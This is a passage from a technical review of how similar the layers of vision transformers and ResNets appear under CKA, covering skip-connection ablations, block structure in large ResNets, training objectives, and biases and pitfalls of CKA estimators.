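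The idealised stream also leaves out a part of real streams that is the same for every image. CKA subtracts this constant part in its first step, but the norm ratio includes it. Suppose the constant part has length 3 and the part that varies between images has length 1, at right angles to it, so that the whole vector has length about 3.2. A branch with an output of length 1 could then cancel the varying part, erasing everything that distinguishes one image from another, and the norm ratio would still be about 3.2.

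In an extreme example, Lappe and Giese studied a giant DINOv2 model with registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. One register token's vector was about ten times as long as any other token's, and its vectors for different images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989. Most of the length came from a few very large values that barely changed between images. Normalisation scales these values down before attention uses the token, and Lappe and Giese argue that the rest of the vector does depend on the image. Skip connections may encourage such large values. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with skip connections develop heavy-tailed activations during training, with a few very large values, while suitably trained transformers without skip connections can avoid this.

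### Training a ViT with one block's skip connections missing

Norm ratios describe a trained network, so they can't show what causes the similarity between its layers. To investigate the cause, Raghu and colleagues trained several ViTs, each with the skip connections removed from a different block. In every model, the layers before that block resembled one another, as did the layers after it, but there was very little similarity between the two groups. When the block was in the middle of the network, performance dropped by 4%.

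This is stronger evidence than the norm ratios are that skip connections make a ViT's layers similar, because similarity changed only between layers on opposite sides of the gap. Layers on the same side were still linked by identity paths and stayed similar.

Performance fell only slightly, even though everything the classifier needed had to pass through an attention sublayer and an MLP with no skip connection to carry a copy of the input around them. Most of that information must therefore have got through. Two layers can have very low CKA even when the later one still has nearly all the information needed to name the object, arranged differently.

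But these models were trained without the connections, so the block could learn to pass on what later blocks needed, and those blocks could learn to use it in its new form. Removing the same connections from a trained ViT would give the later blocks inputs unlike any they had received in training, and accuracy could fall by much more than 4%.

Removing both skip connections at once also does not show which one matters more. Without the skip connection around attention, a patch token can lose its own content when attention averages over the image, a risk the MLP does not pose.

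### Can a ViT do without skip connections altogether?

In *Always Skip Attention*, Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) tested the skip connections around attention and those around the MLPs separately. They trained one ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, without attention skips in any block and another without MLP skips. On CIFAR-10, removing the MLP skips lowered accuracy by about 2%, while removing the attention skips lowered it by about 22%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, the model without attention skips failed to train. They also removed the skip connections from ConvMixer, a convolutional network with a similar layout that mixes positions by convolution instead of attention, and its accuracy changed by less than 0.2%.

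Their explanation rests on the condition number of a layer's output, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A high condition number means that the activations vary enormously along some directions and hardly at all along others, which makes gradient descent slow or unstable. In a trained ViT-Tiny it was about a thousand with the skip connections and approached a million for the attention output alone. The algebra suggests why. Without the softmax that normally scales the attention weights, attention computes

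X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ X W_V

where X is the input and the W's are learned matrices. X appears three times, so the bound on the output's condition number grows with the cube of the input's. Adding X back brings the number down again. Ji and colleagues support the link between these numbers and failed training with experiments, not with a proof.

A language-model experiment also found that removing the skip connections around attention does more harm than removing those around the MLPs, but removing the MLP connections did more harm than in the earlier experiment. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters and measured their loss, where lower is better. The loss was 4.58 with all skip connections, 6.04 without those around the MLPs, and 7.57 without those around attention. A model with no skip connections had a loss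 of 7.58.

Skip connections in a ViT thus both carry the representation forward and make attention trainable. If a ViT without them has dissimilar layers, poor training could be part of the reason. A fair test would need a skipless ViT that trains well, and one now exists. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) removed every skip connection from ViT-Base and trained it on ImageNet with new starting weights. They used two training algorithms, the standard AdamW and SOAP, a second-order method that also accounts for curvature.

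| ViT-Base on ImageNet | Accuracy with AdamW | Accuracy with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without, new starting weights | 78.1% | 80.8% |

The new starting weights encourage each token to attend mostly to itself. They also make two of the attention sublayer's learned matrices together act as a rotation and a uniform rescaling. If a token attended only to itself, the sublayer would only rotate and rescale its vector. Neither change affects CKA, so the representations before and after the sublayer would score 1 even without a skip connection. At the start of training, these weights therefore roughly replace the copying that a skip connection would do.

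Training moves the weights away from their initial values, and the main experiments of Ji and colleagues measure task performance, not CKA between layers. A CKA heatmap of their trained ViT-Base, which has no skip connections, would test the usual explanation better than anything Raghu and colleagues could run in 2021. If that model's layers were also uniform, skip connections would not be necessary for uniformity.

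Ji and colleagues argue that skip connections hinder the formation of more abstract features by repeatedly putting shallow information back into deep layers. To test this, they trained smaller ViTs with and without skip connections, using no labels. They then froze the models and fitted a linear classifier that labels image regions from the tokens of a single layer. Scores are the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. On the VOC2012 dataset, the model without skip connections scored 62.3 and the ordinary one 56.3. On ADE20K, which has more complex scenes, the ordinary model led by 23.7 to 22.5. They suggest that skip connections help there because they mix information from several depths. When the classifier could use several layers at once, the model without skip connections scored slightly higher on ADE20K, 26.3 to 26.0.

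That would fit with early information surviving in the late layers of an ordinary ViT. With the SOAP optimiser, however, the ordinary model beat the skipless one on all three datasets after the full 300 epochs of training, when the classifier used several layers. The advantage of skipless features therefore depends on the optimiser, and none of these scores directly measures whether early information survives.

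Changing the attention mechanism is another option. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) describes a form of attention that let a transformer without skip connections or normalisation match the generalisation of a standard ViT, although the paper calls these results "not extensive".

### Longer and weaker skip connections

*All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced U-ViT, a ViT for diffusion models, which generate pictures by learning to predict the noise in a corrupted image. In addition to the ordinary skip connections, U-ViT has long ones that run directly from early blocks to late ones. These long connections are meant to carry the fine detail needed to predict noise pixel by pixel.

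Bao and colleagues tried several ways of merging the two paths. Adding the early vector hₛ to the late vector hₘ brought no benefit, because hₘ is already the sum of hₛ and the branch outputs in between, so adding hₛ again only changes its coefficient from 1 to 2. Concatenating the two vectors and passing them through a learned linear projection, which can weight and rotate each separately, worked best.

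They then computed CKA between block outputs on CIFAR-10 images at a fixed noise level. Without long connections, blocks 0 to 5 resembled one another, and so did blocks 6 to 11. When long connections were merged by addition, the groups were blocks 0 to 3 and 6 to 11. When they were merged by concatenation, even neighbouring blocks had low similarity. So a ViT can have more skip connections and less similar layers. The projection explains some of this, because it also acts on the main path and interrupts the identity path wherever a long connection arrives. It can't explain the low similarity among the early blocks, which come before any long connection arrives. Perhaps those blocks can change the representation more freely when they no longer have to preserve fine detail for the end of the network.

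Bao and colleagues take the changed representations as support for concatenation. The better picture quality is stronger evidence, because CKA could just as easily change in a worse model.

*i1* (2026) compared nine ranges of starting layers for the long connections in a text-to-image model, and none consistently beat the default, in which layers 1 to 14 all have one. The comparison tested whether connections that start near the middle of the network could be dropped. These bridge fewer blocks, so the stream may have changed less by the point where they rejoin it.

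Giving deeper layers extra information from early layers may hurt classification. *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections* (2025) tested a ViT-Tiny whose deeper layers reuse values computed by the first layer's attention. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 got worse, possibly because these barely processed values disrupt the step-by-step extraction of features. The method was designed for language models, and the test was preliminary and used small datasets.

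*Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2024) weakened the ordinary skip connections in a masked autoencoder, a ViT that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. It multiplied what the skip connections carry by a factor that went as low as 0.8. The model learned better representations than a version with the factor fixed at 1, and the paper attributes most of the gain to the weaker connections. Twelve multiplications by 0.8 would leave about 7% of a vector's original length. With such factors, early content reaches the last blocks at full strength only if the branches keep writing it again.

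## Is high similarity across depth peculiar to vision transformers?

ResNets have skip connections too, and some of them develop long runs of layers that are nearly identical under CKA. Nguyen and colleagues described these runs in 2020, a year before the comparison with ViTs. They trained ResNets of many sizes on CIFAR-10, with up to 164 layers or up to ten times the usual number of channels. The smaller networks produced an ordinary checkerboard heatmap. The heatmaps of the larger ones also had a big bright square, mostly in the last two of the three stages. They called this pattern "block structure", where "block" means the square and not a residual block.

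### Large ResNets on small datasets

Whether the square forms seems to depend on the size of the network relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on less of CIFAR-10, the square appeared in narrower and shallower networks. On CIFAR-100, it appeared only at greater depths, so they added ResNets with 218 and 224 layers.

High similarity across depth doesn't require skip connections. Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNets of several widths without them and again saw a square of high similarity between layers in the wide ones. They couldn't repeat the test with deep networks, which perform poorly without skip connections.

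The layers in the square mostly share one direction. Each layer's first principal component accounted for a large part of the variance and arranged the images in much the same way as in the other layers. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this component from every layer, the square nearly vanished. In networks without a square, the first component accounted for little of the variance, and removing it left the heatmap mostly unchanged.

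A single shared direction can be enough because linear CKA weights components by their variance. Suppose the first component carries half the variance in two layers and arranges the images identically in both. The other half lies evenly across 99 further components, which have nothing in common between the two layers. Then

CKA = 0.5² / (0.5² + 99 × (0.5/99)²) = 0.99

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much these layers contribute to the classification. They fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose steadily with depth in networks without the square, but hardly improved across the layers inside the square. They then deleted residual blocks one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting blocks from the middle stage had little effect on test accuracy in networks with the square, whereas accuracy fell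 in networks without it.

They suggest that the square may be a sign of redundant blocks. But the ReLUs in the branches inside it set about the same share of activations to zero as ReLUs elsewhere in the network, so these branches were not simply idle or linear.

### A few images behind the pattern

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, measured how strongly each image activates the dominant component. A few images had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another copy trained from a different random seed.

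The group then left the most dominant images out of the CKA calculation. The square, which marks a long run of similar layers, disappeared in all three copies of ResNet-164 that they examined when they removed the top 10%, and in one copy removing 1% was enough. The layers had looked nearly identical because of a small group of images with similar backgrounds.

To check that colour was responsible, they filled the whole image with copies of its top left pixel. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs with blue backgrounds did, while a plain white one activated them much less. In the second network it was the other way round.

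The same images dominated at layers 250 and 500 of a ResNet-164. If we count three recordings per convolution and one per addition, the network has about 570 recorded layers in three equal stages, so these two layers are in different stages. Layers of a ResNet can therefore share a dominant component even when their widths and resolutions differ and the identity path between them is interrupted.

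Several changes to training weakened or removed the square, including randomly changing the colours of the training pictures, using smaller batches, and starting from a network already trained on other data. The most direct change was a penalty that applied whenever the first component carried more than 20% of a layer's variance. It removed the square without lowering accuracy, which went from 94.4% to 94.5% for a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 75.2% for a ResNet-224 on CIFAR-100. Nguyen and colleagues caution that such changes to training could improve accuracy for other reasons.

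ViT heatmaps may not be bright for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks on small datasets, while Raghu and colleagues trained most of their ViTs on 300 million images. In ResNets, the square is less likely to appear with more training data. Recomputing a ViT heatmap without its most dominant images would test whether the reason is the same, and would take little compute.

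### Changing one part of the architecture at a time

ViTs and ResNets differ in how positions exchange information, whether width and resolution stay constant, and how strong and continuous the path through the skip connections is. Other networks combine some of these properties differently. All six networks in the table have skip connections.

| Network | How positions exchange information | Width and resolution |
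|---|---|---|
| ViT | Attention across the whole picture | Constant |
| MLP-Mixer | An MLP across all positions, with the same weights for every picture | Constant |
| ConvMixer | Convolution | Constant |
| Swin Transformer | Attention within small windows | Change between stages |
| ConvNeXt | Convolution | Change between stages |
| ResNet | Convolution | Change between stages |

MLP-Mixer is close to a ViT without attention. Raghu and colleagues included layer-similarity heatmaps of several MLP-Mixers in an appendix and called the results preliminary. At every model size, the layers fell into two groups, a small one at the start and a larger one after it, with little similarity between them. Overall, Raghu and colleagues judged the Mixers to behave more like ViTs than like ResNets.

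Like a ViT, an MLP-Mixer has an uninterrupted identity path from its first block to its last, but its layers still split into two groups. A continuous path and a constant width are therefore not enough to make a network's layers uniform. The early branches can evidently change the running sum so much that later layers no longer resemble earlier ones. Attention doesn't guarantee uniformity either, since the diffusion ViT of Bao and colleagues split into two halves when it had only its ordinary skip connections.

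The Swin Transformer uses attention but has stages like a ResNet. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) plotted heatmaps of the similarity between layers in two copies of SwinV2-B, a version of Swin. They trained one copy with labels and the other with SimMIM, a method in which the network predicts the pixels in hidden parts of a picture. Representations were almost the same across the layers of the SimMIM copy but differed from layer to layer in the copy trained with labels.

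So a network can have stages and still be very uniform. But 18 of SwinV2-B's 24 blocks are in the third stage, where they all have the same width and resolution. More than half the cells in a heatmap of all the block outputs would therefore compare two blocks from that stage. The result would be more convincing if the blocks were spread evenly over the stages.

In ordinary ResNets, high similarity is mostly between nearby layers. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) found high similarity between the outputs of neighbouring blocks, even across copies of ResNet-50 that started from different random weights.

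ConvMixer and ConvNeXt, the two remaining networks in the table, would help to separate the causes, but none of the heatmap studies discussed here covers either. A ConvMixer heatmap would show how uniform a network of constant shape can be without attention. ConvNeXt is a ResNet updated with design choices and training methods from transformers. If its heatmap looked like an older ResNet's, modern training alone could not explain the ViT's uniformity. Xie and colleagues examined RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large kernels, but they measured how its kernels spread over the picture, not how similar its layers are.

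### The same ViT with three training objectives

Xie and colleagues also kept the architecture fixed and changed the training, comparing ViT-B models trained with labels, with SimMIM, and with MoCo v3, which trains a model to give two altered versions of a picture similar representations. CKA between layers ranged from about 0.5 to 1 in the model trained with labels and from about 0.9 to 1 in the SimMIM model. The range in the MoCo v3 model was close to that of the SimMIM model.

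Xie and colleagues therefore say that the layers of a supervised ViT learn "different representation structures", although Raghu and colleagues had called supervised ViTs highly uniform. The two descriptions are compatible because a supervised ViT's layers are more alike than a ResNet's but less alike than those of a ViT trained with SimMIM.

MoCo v3's layers were similar to one another, as SimMIM's were, even though MoCo v3 doesn't predict pixels. SimMIM's uniformity may therefore not be due to its task, although having to predict pixels at the end could lead a network to keep pixel-level information throughout.

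The reach of attention doesn't explain the difference either, because MoCo v3 resembled the supervised model in its attention but SimMIM in its CKA scores. In both the supervised and MoCo v3 models, attention was partly local in the lower layers and became more global higher up, while the SimMIM model had local and global heads in every layer. The three training methods also alter the training images in different ways, so the objective may not be the only cause of the difference.

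Fine-tuning with labels doesn't completely undo the effect of earlier training. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the SimMIM version of SwinV2-B for classification, and its layers remained more alike than those of a copy trained with labels from the start.

To check the heatmaps, they filled the first nine layers of SwinV2-B's third stage with weights from nine randomly chosen layers of that stage, then fine-tuned the network. In locating human joints, the SimMIM version's score fell by 0.3 points from 75.5, and the supervised version's fell by 0.9 points from 75.8. In depth estimation, the error rose by 14% for SimMIM and 18% for the supervised version. SimMIM's layers were more interchangeable, as expected from their CKA scores, but the depth-estimation results show that their order still mattered.

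The training objective appears to influence convolutional networks too. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* summarises earlier CKA studies, some on ResNets. It reports that supervised models concentrate class information in their deeper layers, while self-supervised models, which learn without labels, spread various attributes throughout the network.

The choice of test images also affects CKA scores. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, using one layer from each model. Pairs with very high or very low average CKA had stable scores across datasets, while pairs in the middle varied more. The same may hold for layers within a model. If so, the supervised ViT's lower limit of about 0.5 would be less reliable than SimMIM's 0.9.

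The study also tested whether pairs of models that were more similar than others on one dataset were also more similar on another. Whether they were depended strongly on the training objective, while architecture and size did not appear to be major factors. The study didn't compare layers within a model, so it can't show whether architecture matters much for similarity across depth.

### What happens on small datasets?

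*Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* compared a six-block ViT with a ResNet-18 of similar size (9.6 and 11.5 million parameters). The ViT was much less accurate on both CIFAR-10 (81.4% against 92.8%) and CIFAR-100 (54.3% against 70.7%). The matches between ViT depths and ResNet depths that Raghu and colleagues had found did not appear on either dataset.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the networks were almost equally accurate (95.2% and 95.8%). Their lower layers again matched each other, and the ViT's top layers had no counterpart in the ResNet. The paper suggests that SVHN is simple enough for a ViT to learn local attention. Another possible reason is that SVHN has about 600,000 pictures, ten times as many as either CIFAR dataset, though the paper doesn't state how many it used for training.

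All these heatmaps compare a ViT with a ResNet. They show that the correspondence between the two architectures depends on the data, but they don't show whether the layers of a ViT trained on little data are highly similar to one another.

### Do the layers change together during training?

CKA can also compare a layer with itself at different points in training. Sharon and Dar (2024) did this in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* for ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, mainly on CIFAR-10. They trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, continuing long after the networks had fitted the training pictures perfectly.

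They divide training into three periods. The network first learns general patterns, then memorises unusual or mislabelled pictures, and then keeps changing after it fits all the training pictures. In the ViT, the representations changed abruptly between these periods and at about the same time across layers, most clearly in blocks 4 to 12. In the ResNet, the changes were more gradual, and only some layers changed at the boundaries between periods.

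Sharon and Dar placed the first boundary by hand, partly by looking at the CKA plots, so it is not surprising that the plots change there. The fact that the layers changed together is better evidence, because they could still have changed at different times.

They attribute the ViT's synchronised layers to its skip connections, relying on the findings of Raghu and colleagues. Similar layers would change in sync with or without skip connections. If blocks 4 and 10 arrange the images in nearly the same way both before and after a transition, block 10 has to change whenever block 4 does. But two very different layers can also change at the same time, so synchronised changes don't prove that the layers are similar.

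ViT layers don't always change together. Raghu and colleagues fine-tuned ViTs pretrained on JFT-300M. On every new dataset, the first four or five blocks kept nearly the same representations. The network as a whole changed little on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and more on medical and satellite images. If the later blocks change a lot while the early ones stay the same, the two groups can't be nearly identical to each other both before and after fine-tuning.

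In large ResNets, the bright square forms early. Nguyen and colleagues found traces of it after one epoch in a ResNet-110, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300. But the representations kept changing, as did the images that dominated them. During the first half of training, the layers in the square had low similarity to the same layers at the end. Two heatmaps can therefore look alike even when the representations behind them are very different.

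### How much of the contrast comes from architecture?

Raghu and colleagues trained both their ViTs and their ResNets to predict labels on the same data, so a difference in data or objective can't explain why the ViTs' layers were more similar to one another. Architecture is the most likely explanation, although the two kinds of network may also need different training settings.

It is harder to say which part of the architecture is responsible. The evidence is strongest for skip connections, since removing them from one block split the ViT's heatmap in two. But the MLP-Mixers also had skip connections, and their layers still split into two groups. Attention might explain that difference, but the evidence comes from preliminary heatmaps in a short appendix. The effect of constant width and resolution is the least certain, because no experiment here changes only the shape of the network. One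 could test it by adding stages to a ViT while keeping global attention, the training data and the objective the same.

The size of the contrast also depends on training. With SimMIM, the lowest similarity score in a ViT-B rose from about 0.5 to 0.9, so comparing this model with a supervised ResNet would exaggerate the effect of architecture. On a small dataset, a very deep ResNet could have a long run of similar layers, and the contrast with a ViT might shrink. Architecture probably explains most of the difference between supervised ViTs and ResNets trained on the same large dataset, but that doesn't make high similarity across depth peculiar to ViTs.

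## When is a CKA score an artefact of the measurement?

Two unrelated layers can get a CKA score of 0.99. This happens with the standard formula when a layer produces far more activations per image than there are images in the sample, which is normal for image networks.

### Why random numbers look alike

Suppose each of n images has p activations, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An image's dot product with itself is a sum of p squares, so it is about p. Its dot product with another image is a sum of p positive and negative terms, which mostly cancel and leave a total of roughly √p in size. The Gram matrix therefore has n large entries on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

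A second layer of unrelated random numbers has a Gram matrix of the same shape. Multiplied entry by entry, the two diagonals contribute n × p², and the other entries cancel out on average. Each matrix multiplied with itself gives n × p² + n² × p. Dividing the first result by the second gives

CKA between unrelated layers ≈ p / (n + p)

A ViT-B/16 layer flattened over all its tokens has 151,296 activations per image. With 1,024 images, pure noise scores 151,296 / 152,320, or 0.99.

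| What stands for an image | Activations | 1,024 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, one token or an average of tokens | 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, last stage, averaged over positions | 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, last stage, flattened | 100,352 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| ViT-Base, all tokens, flattened | 151,296 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
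| ResNet-50, first stage, flattened | 802,816 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Even the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images is too small to measure CKA accurately on flattened layers. The error can look like a real difference between the architectures. It would raise scores evenly across a ViT's heatmap, because every ViT block has the same width, but would vary from stage to stage in a ResNet.

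The figures in the table are a worst case, because most of the variance in real activations lies along relatively few directions. The noise level depends on a layer's effective dimension, usually measured by the participation ratio, which is the square of the summed variances along the principal components divided by the sum of the squared variances. A layer whose variance is spread equally over 100 components has an effective dimension of 100 however many neurons it has, and with 1,024 images its noise level would be 100 / 1,124, or 0.09. However, nobody knows a layer's effective dimension before measuring it.

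Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed the effect on random and real data. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. According to the approximation they quote, which extends the one above to unequal widths, the ordinary score should climb from 0.07 to 0.71 as columns are added. A corrected version of CKA stayed near zero throughout.

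They then compared layers of two convolutional networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that the responses no longer matched the pictures. With the ordinary estimator, brain scans (fMRI) scored only slightly higher when matched than when shuffled, and magnetic recordings (MEG) scored the same either way. With the corrected estimator, shuffled data scored zero, and only the matched fMRI data kept a small positive score.

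### Correcting the estimator

The trouble comes from comparing each image with itself, so the correction, which Song and colleagues derived, leaves those comparisons out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let Σ stand for the sum of all entries of a matrix. Then

HSIC₁ = [tr(K̃L̃) + ΣK̃ × ΣL̃ / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 × Σ(K̃L̃) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term compares the two layers over pairs of different images, and the other two do the centring. With four or more images, HSIC₁ equals the true value on average. The correction can also push a CKA score slightly below zero.

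The correction also makes small batches usable. Nguyen and colleagues compute HSIC₁ for each batch, average the numerator and the two parts of the denominator separately, and then divide. They prove that the result converges to the value for the full dataset. Averaging wouldn't remove the ordinary estimator's error, which depends on the size of each batch and doesn't shrink as batches are added.

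Raghu and colleagues used the corrected minibatch version of CKA to compare ViTs and ResNets, so the uniformity of their ViT heatmaps does not come from using too few images. The correction also explains why batch size barely affected their scores.

A smaller error remains. HSIC₁ is unbiased, but CKA is a ratio with a square root in it, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a distance that skips the normalisation:

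CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 × HSIC(K, L)

This measure has an unbiased estimator. The bound on its error shrinks as images and neurons are added, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the space of images is. Xiong and colleagues don't recommend the measure over others in general. Its drawback for comparing layers is that two layers with the same arrangement of images are far apart if one has larger activations.

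Sampling neurons can cause an error in the other direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the usual corrected estimator scores too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. They multiply the true score by a factor to predict what the estimator gives:

factor = 1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

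Here γ is the effective dimension of each layer and Q is the number of neurons recorded from it. Recording 200 random neurons from each of two perfectly matched layers with an effective dimension of 300 gives a score of 0.40. This is a serious problem for brain recordings. It matters less for image networks, where researchers can record every activation, but it can return if they keep only a random subset of channels or tokens to save memory.

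### Moving one image

With enough images and the right estimator, a score can still depend on a handful of pictures. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a set of activations, copied it, and moved some of the points in the copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / s² × √γ

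where ρ is the share of points left in place, m is their average position relative to the centre of the whole set, s² is the average squared length of a centred point, and γ is the effective dimension.

After centring, moving every point but one is the same as moving that one point the other way, so the formula also covers a single outlier, with ρ = 1/n. For 10,000 images, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier whose original vector has ordinary length, the CKA limit is 10 / 9,999, or about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 images keep the same arrangement.

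Davari and colleagues first tested CKA on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away. Nothing changed within either cube, and a flat boundary could still separate the cubes, but linear CKA between the original and shifted points soon fell below 0.2. Its limit, according to the formula, is about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel fell too, unless the kernel was so narrow that it compared only close neighbours.

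The second test used the last hidden layer of a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier separated the classes in that layer's activations with about 91% accuracy. Davari and colleagues shifted the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly zero, though a single linear classifier still classified more than 90% of both versions correctly. Shifting the activations of just one image also lowered the score drastically, but required a much larger shift.

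The theorem applies to the ordinary CKA estimator. The corrected estimator leaves out each image's dot product with itself, so a single extreme image affects it less. A group of images that are extreme in the same direction still has its full effect, because their dot products with one another remain.

An outlier lowers the CKA score if only one of the two layers has it, and raises the score if both do. Suppose two layers are unrelated, except that ten of 10,000 images have an extra component in both layers, ten times as long as an ordinary image's vector and along a direction no other image uses. If the rest of each layer has an effective dimension of 100, CKA is about 0.5 with either estimator. Shared outliers are the greater concern in networks with skip connections, which can carry an extreme component through many layers. The dominant images in very large ResNets are an example from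 ordinary training.

### Steering the heatmap

Davari and colleagues also changed heatmaps on purpose. They took trained networks and trained them further to match a heatmap chosen in advance while keeping their original outputs. If accuracy fell too far, the procedure gave less weight to matching the heatmap. The networks below are a small convolutional network and a ViT with eight blocks, both trained on CIFAR-10.

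| Target for the heatmap | Accuracy, convolutional network | Accuracy, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layer more similar | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| All layers more similar | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| All layers less similar | 85.4% | 85.2% |

Convolutional networks made to produce CKA heatmaps resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot still reached at least 85.3% accuracy. Wide ResNet-34s were also made to match the heatmap of a narrow one, with accuracy changing by about half a percentage point.

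Networks with the same accuracy can evidently have very different heatmaps. Making all the layers less similar lowered the ViT's accuracy by 3.5 points, much more than any other change in the table. Perhaps it is harder to make layers dissimilar in a network with an identity path from end to end, but this result comes from one small model.

This doesn't do much damage to the comparison of ViTs with ResNets, because nobody trained those networks to produce a particular heatmap. Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it, and they reserve their strongest warning for models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled. They also looked at how the convolutional network had made all its layers more similar, and found that in its last hidden layer, part of a single class had moved far from everything else in one direction, much as in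 the theorem. Recomputing the heatmap without extreme images might well have exposed the manipulation.

Activity unrelated to the task can lower a CKA score even without outliers. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train recurrent networks to solve a task differently from an earlier network by penalising similarity between the two. They decided against using CKA for the penalty because a network could keep the old solution in one part of its activity and push CKA arbitrarily close to zero by filling the rest with activity unrelated to the task.

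CKA between two layers can be low even when the second preserves every feature of the first. For example, if the first layer has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and the second keeps them unchanged but adds noise with a variance of 9 along each of 100 unused directions, their CKA is 0.11.

### Which numbers stand for an image?

A ViT block produces 197 vectors for each image, but CKA needs one row per image. Researchers can use the CLS token, average the patch tokens, or concatenate all the tokens. These choices produce different Gram matrices, so they can produce different heatmaps of the same network.

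If the tokens are concatenated, the Gram matrix is the sum of the matrices for each position, so the top left patch of one picture is compared only with the top left patch of another. Averaging the tokens instead compares every patch of one picture with every patch of the other. For example, if pictures had only two positions and one feature, fur, a picture with fur on the left would be (1, 0) and one with fur on the right would be (0, 1). Concatenated, the two have a dot product of 0. Averaged, both become 0.5 and appear identical. High similarity between averaged layers therefore doesn't show whether the layout of the picture has been preserved.

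Before the first attention sublayer, the CLS token is identical for every image, so its centred activations are all zero and CKA is undefined (zero divided by zero). A CKA heatmap of CLS tokens mainly reflects how that token collects information about the image, so it can show large changes between layers even when the patch tokens stay much the same.

The resolution of a convolutional network falls from stage to stage, which may also affect its CKA scores. If an object moves by a few pixels, its activations in the first stage of a ResNet-50 move to different columns of the matrix, while in the last stage they may stay in the same ones. Some of the low similarity between early and late ResNet layers could come from this change of resolution, which a ViT doesn't have. One test would be to average every stage's maps down to the last stage's 7 × 7 grid before computing CKA. If the early and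 late stages then looked much more alike, part of the contrast with ViTs would be an artefact of resolution.

Comparisons between models can also confuse the effect of training with the effect of where activations were recorded. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* usually used the penultimate layer of supervised models, the average pooling layer of self-supervised ones, and the output of the image encoder for models trained on images and text. The paper attributes differences between these groups to the training objective, but the groups also differed in where activations were recorded. It also reports that 10,000 varied images give an accurate linear CKA score on a dataset the size of ImageNet. That result holds for one vector per image, and it would be a mistake to apply it to flattened layers with an uncorrected estimator.

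Some tokens have very long vectors, such as Lappe and Giese's register token. Length alone doesn't distort the CKA score if the vector hardly changes between images, as was the case there, because centring removes the constant part. But a token whose image-dependent part was ten times as long as that of any other token could distort the score. Alongside 196 ordinary tokens, it would account for 100/296, or about a third, of the total variance.

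A long, constant vector can also distort CKA if it appears at a different position in each image. Centring works column by column, so it can't remove a vector that is at position 12 in one image and position 150 in the next. The Gram matrix would then group images by the position of the long token. If skip connections carried that token through the following blocks, those blocks would score as similar for that reason alone. Leaving out the longest tokens, or scaling every token to the same length first, would test for this.

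### Twelve versions of one measure

The name "CKA" covers several different calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in five published code packages. The versions differ in the kernel, in the estimator of HSIC, and in whether they report the cosine or the angle. For example, a cosine of 0.8 is the same result as an angle of 0.64 radians.

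The versions of CKA gave widely different scores on the same two datasets, and no simple rescaling converts one version's scores into another's. The test data had only 40 examples with 20 features each. The ordinary estimator gives about 0.33 even for unrelated data of that shape, so differences between estimators should be much larger there than in a study with thousands of images. Still, a score of 0.8 in one paper and 0.6 in another may differ only because the papers used different code packages.

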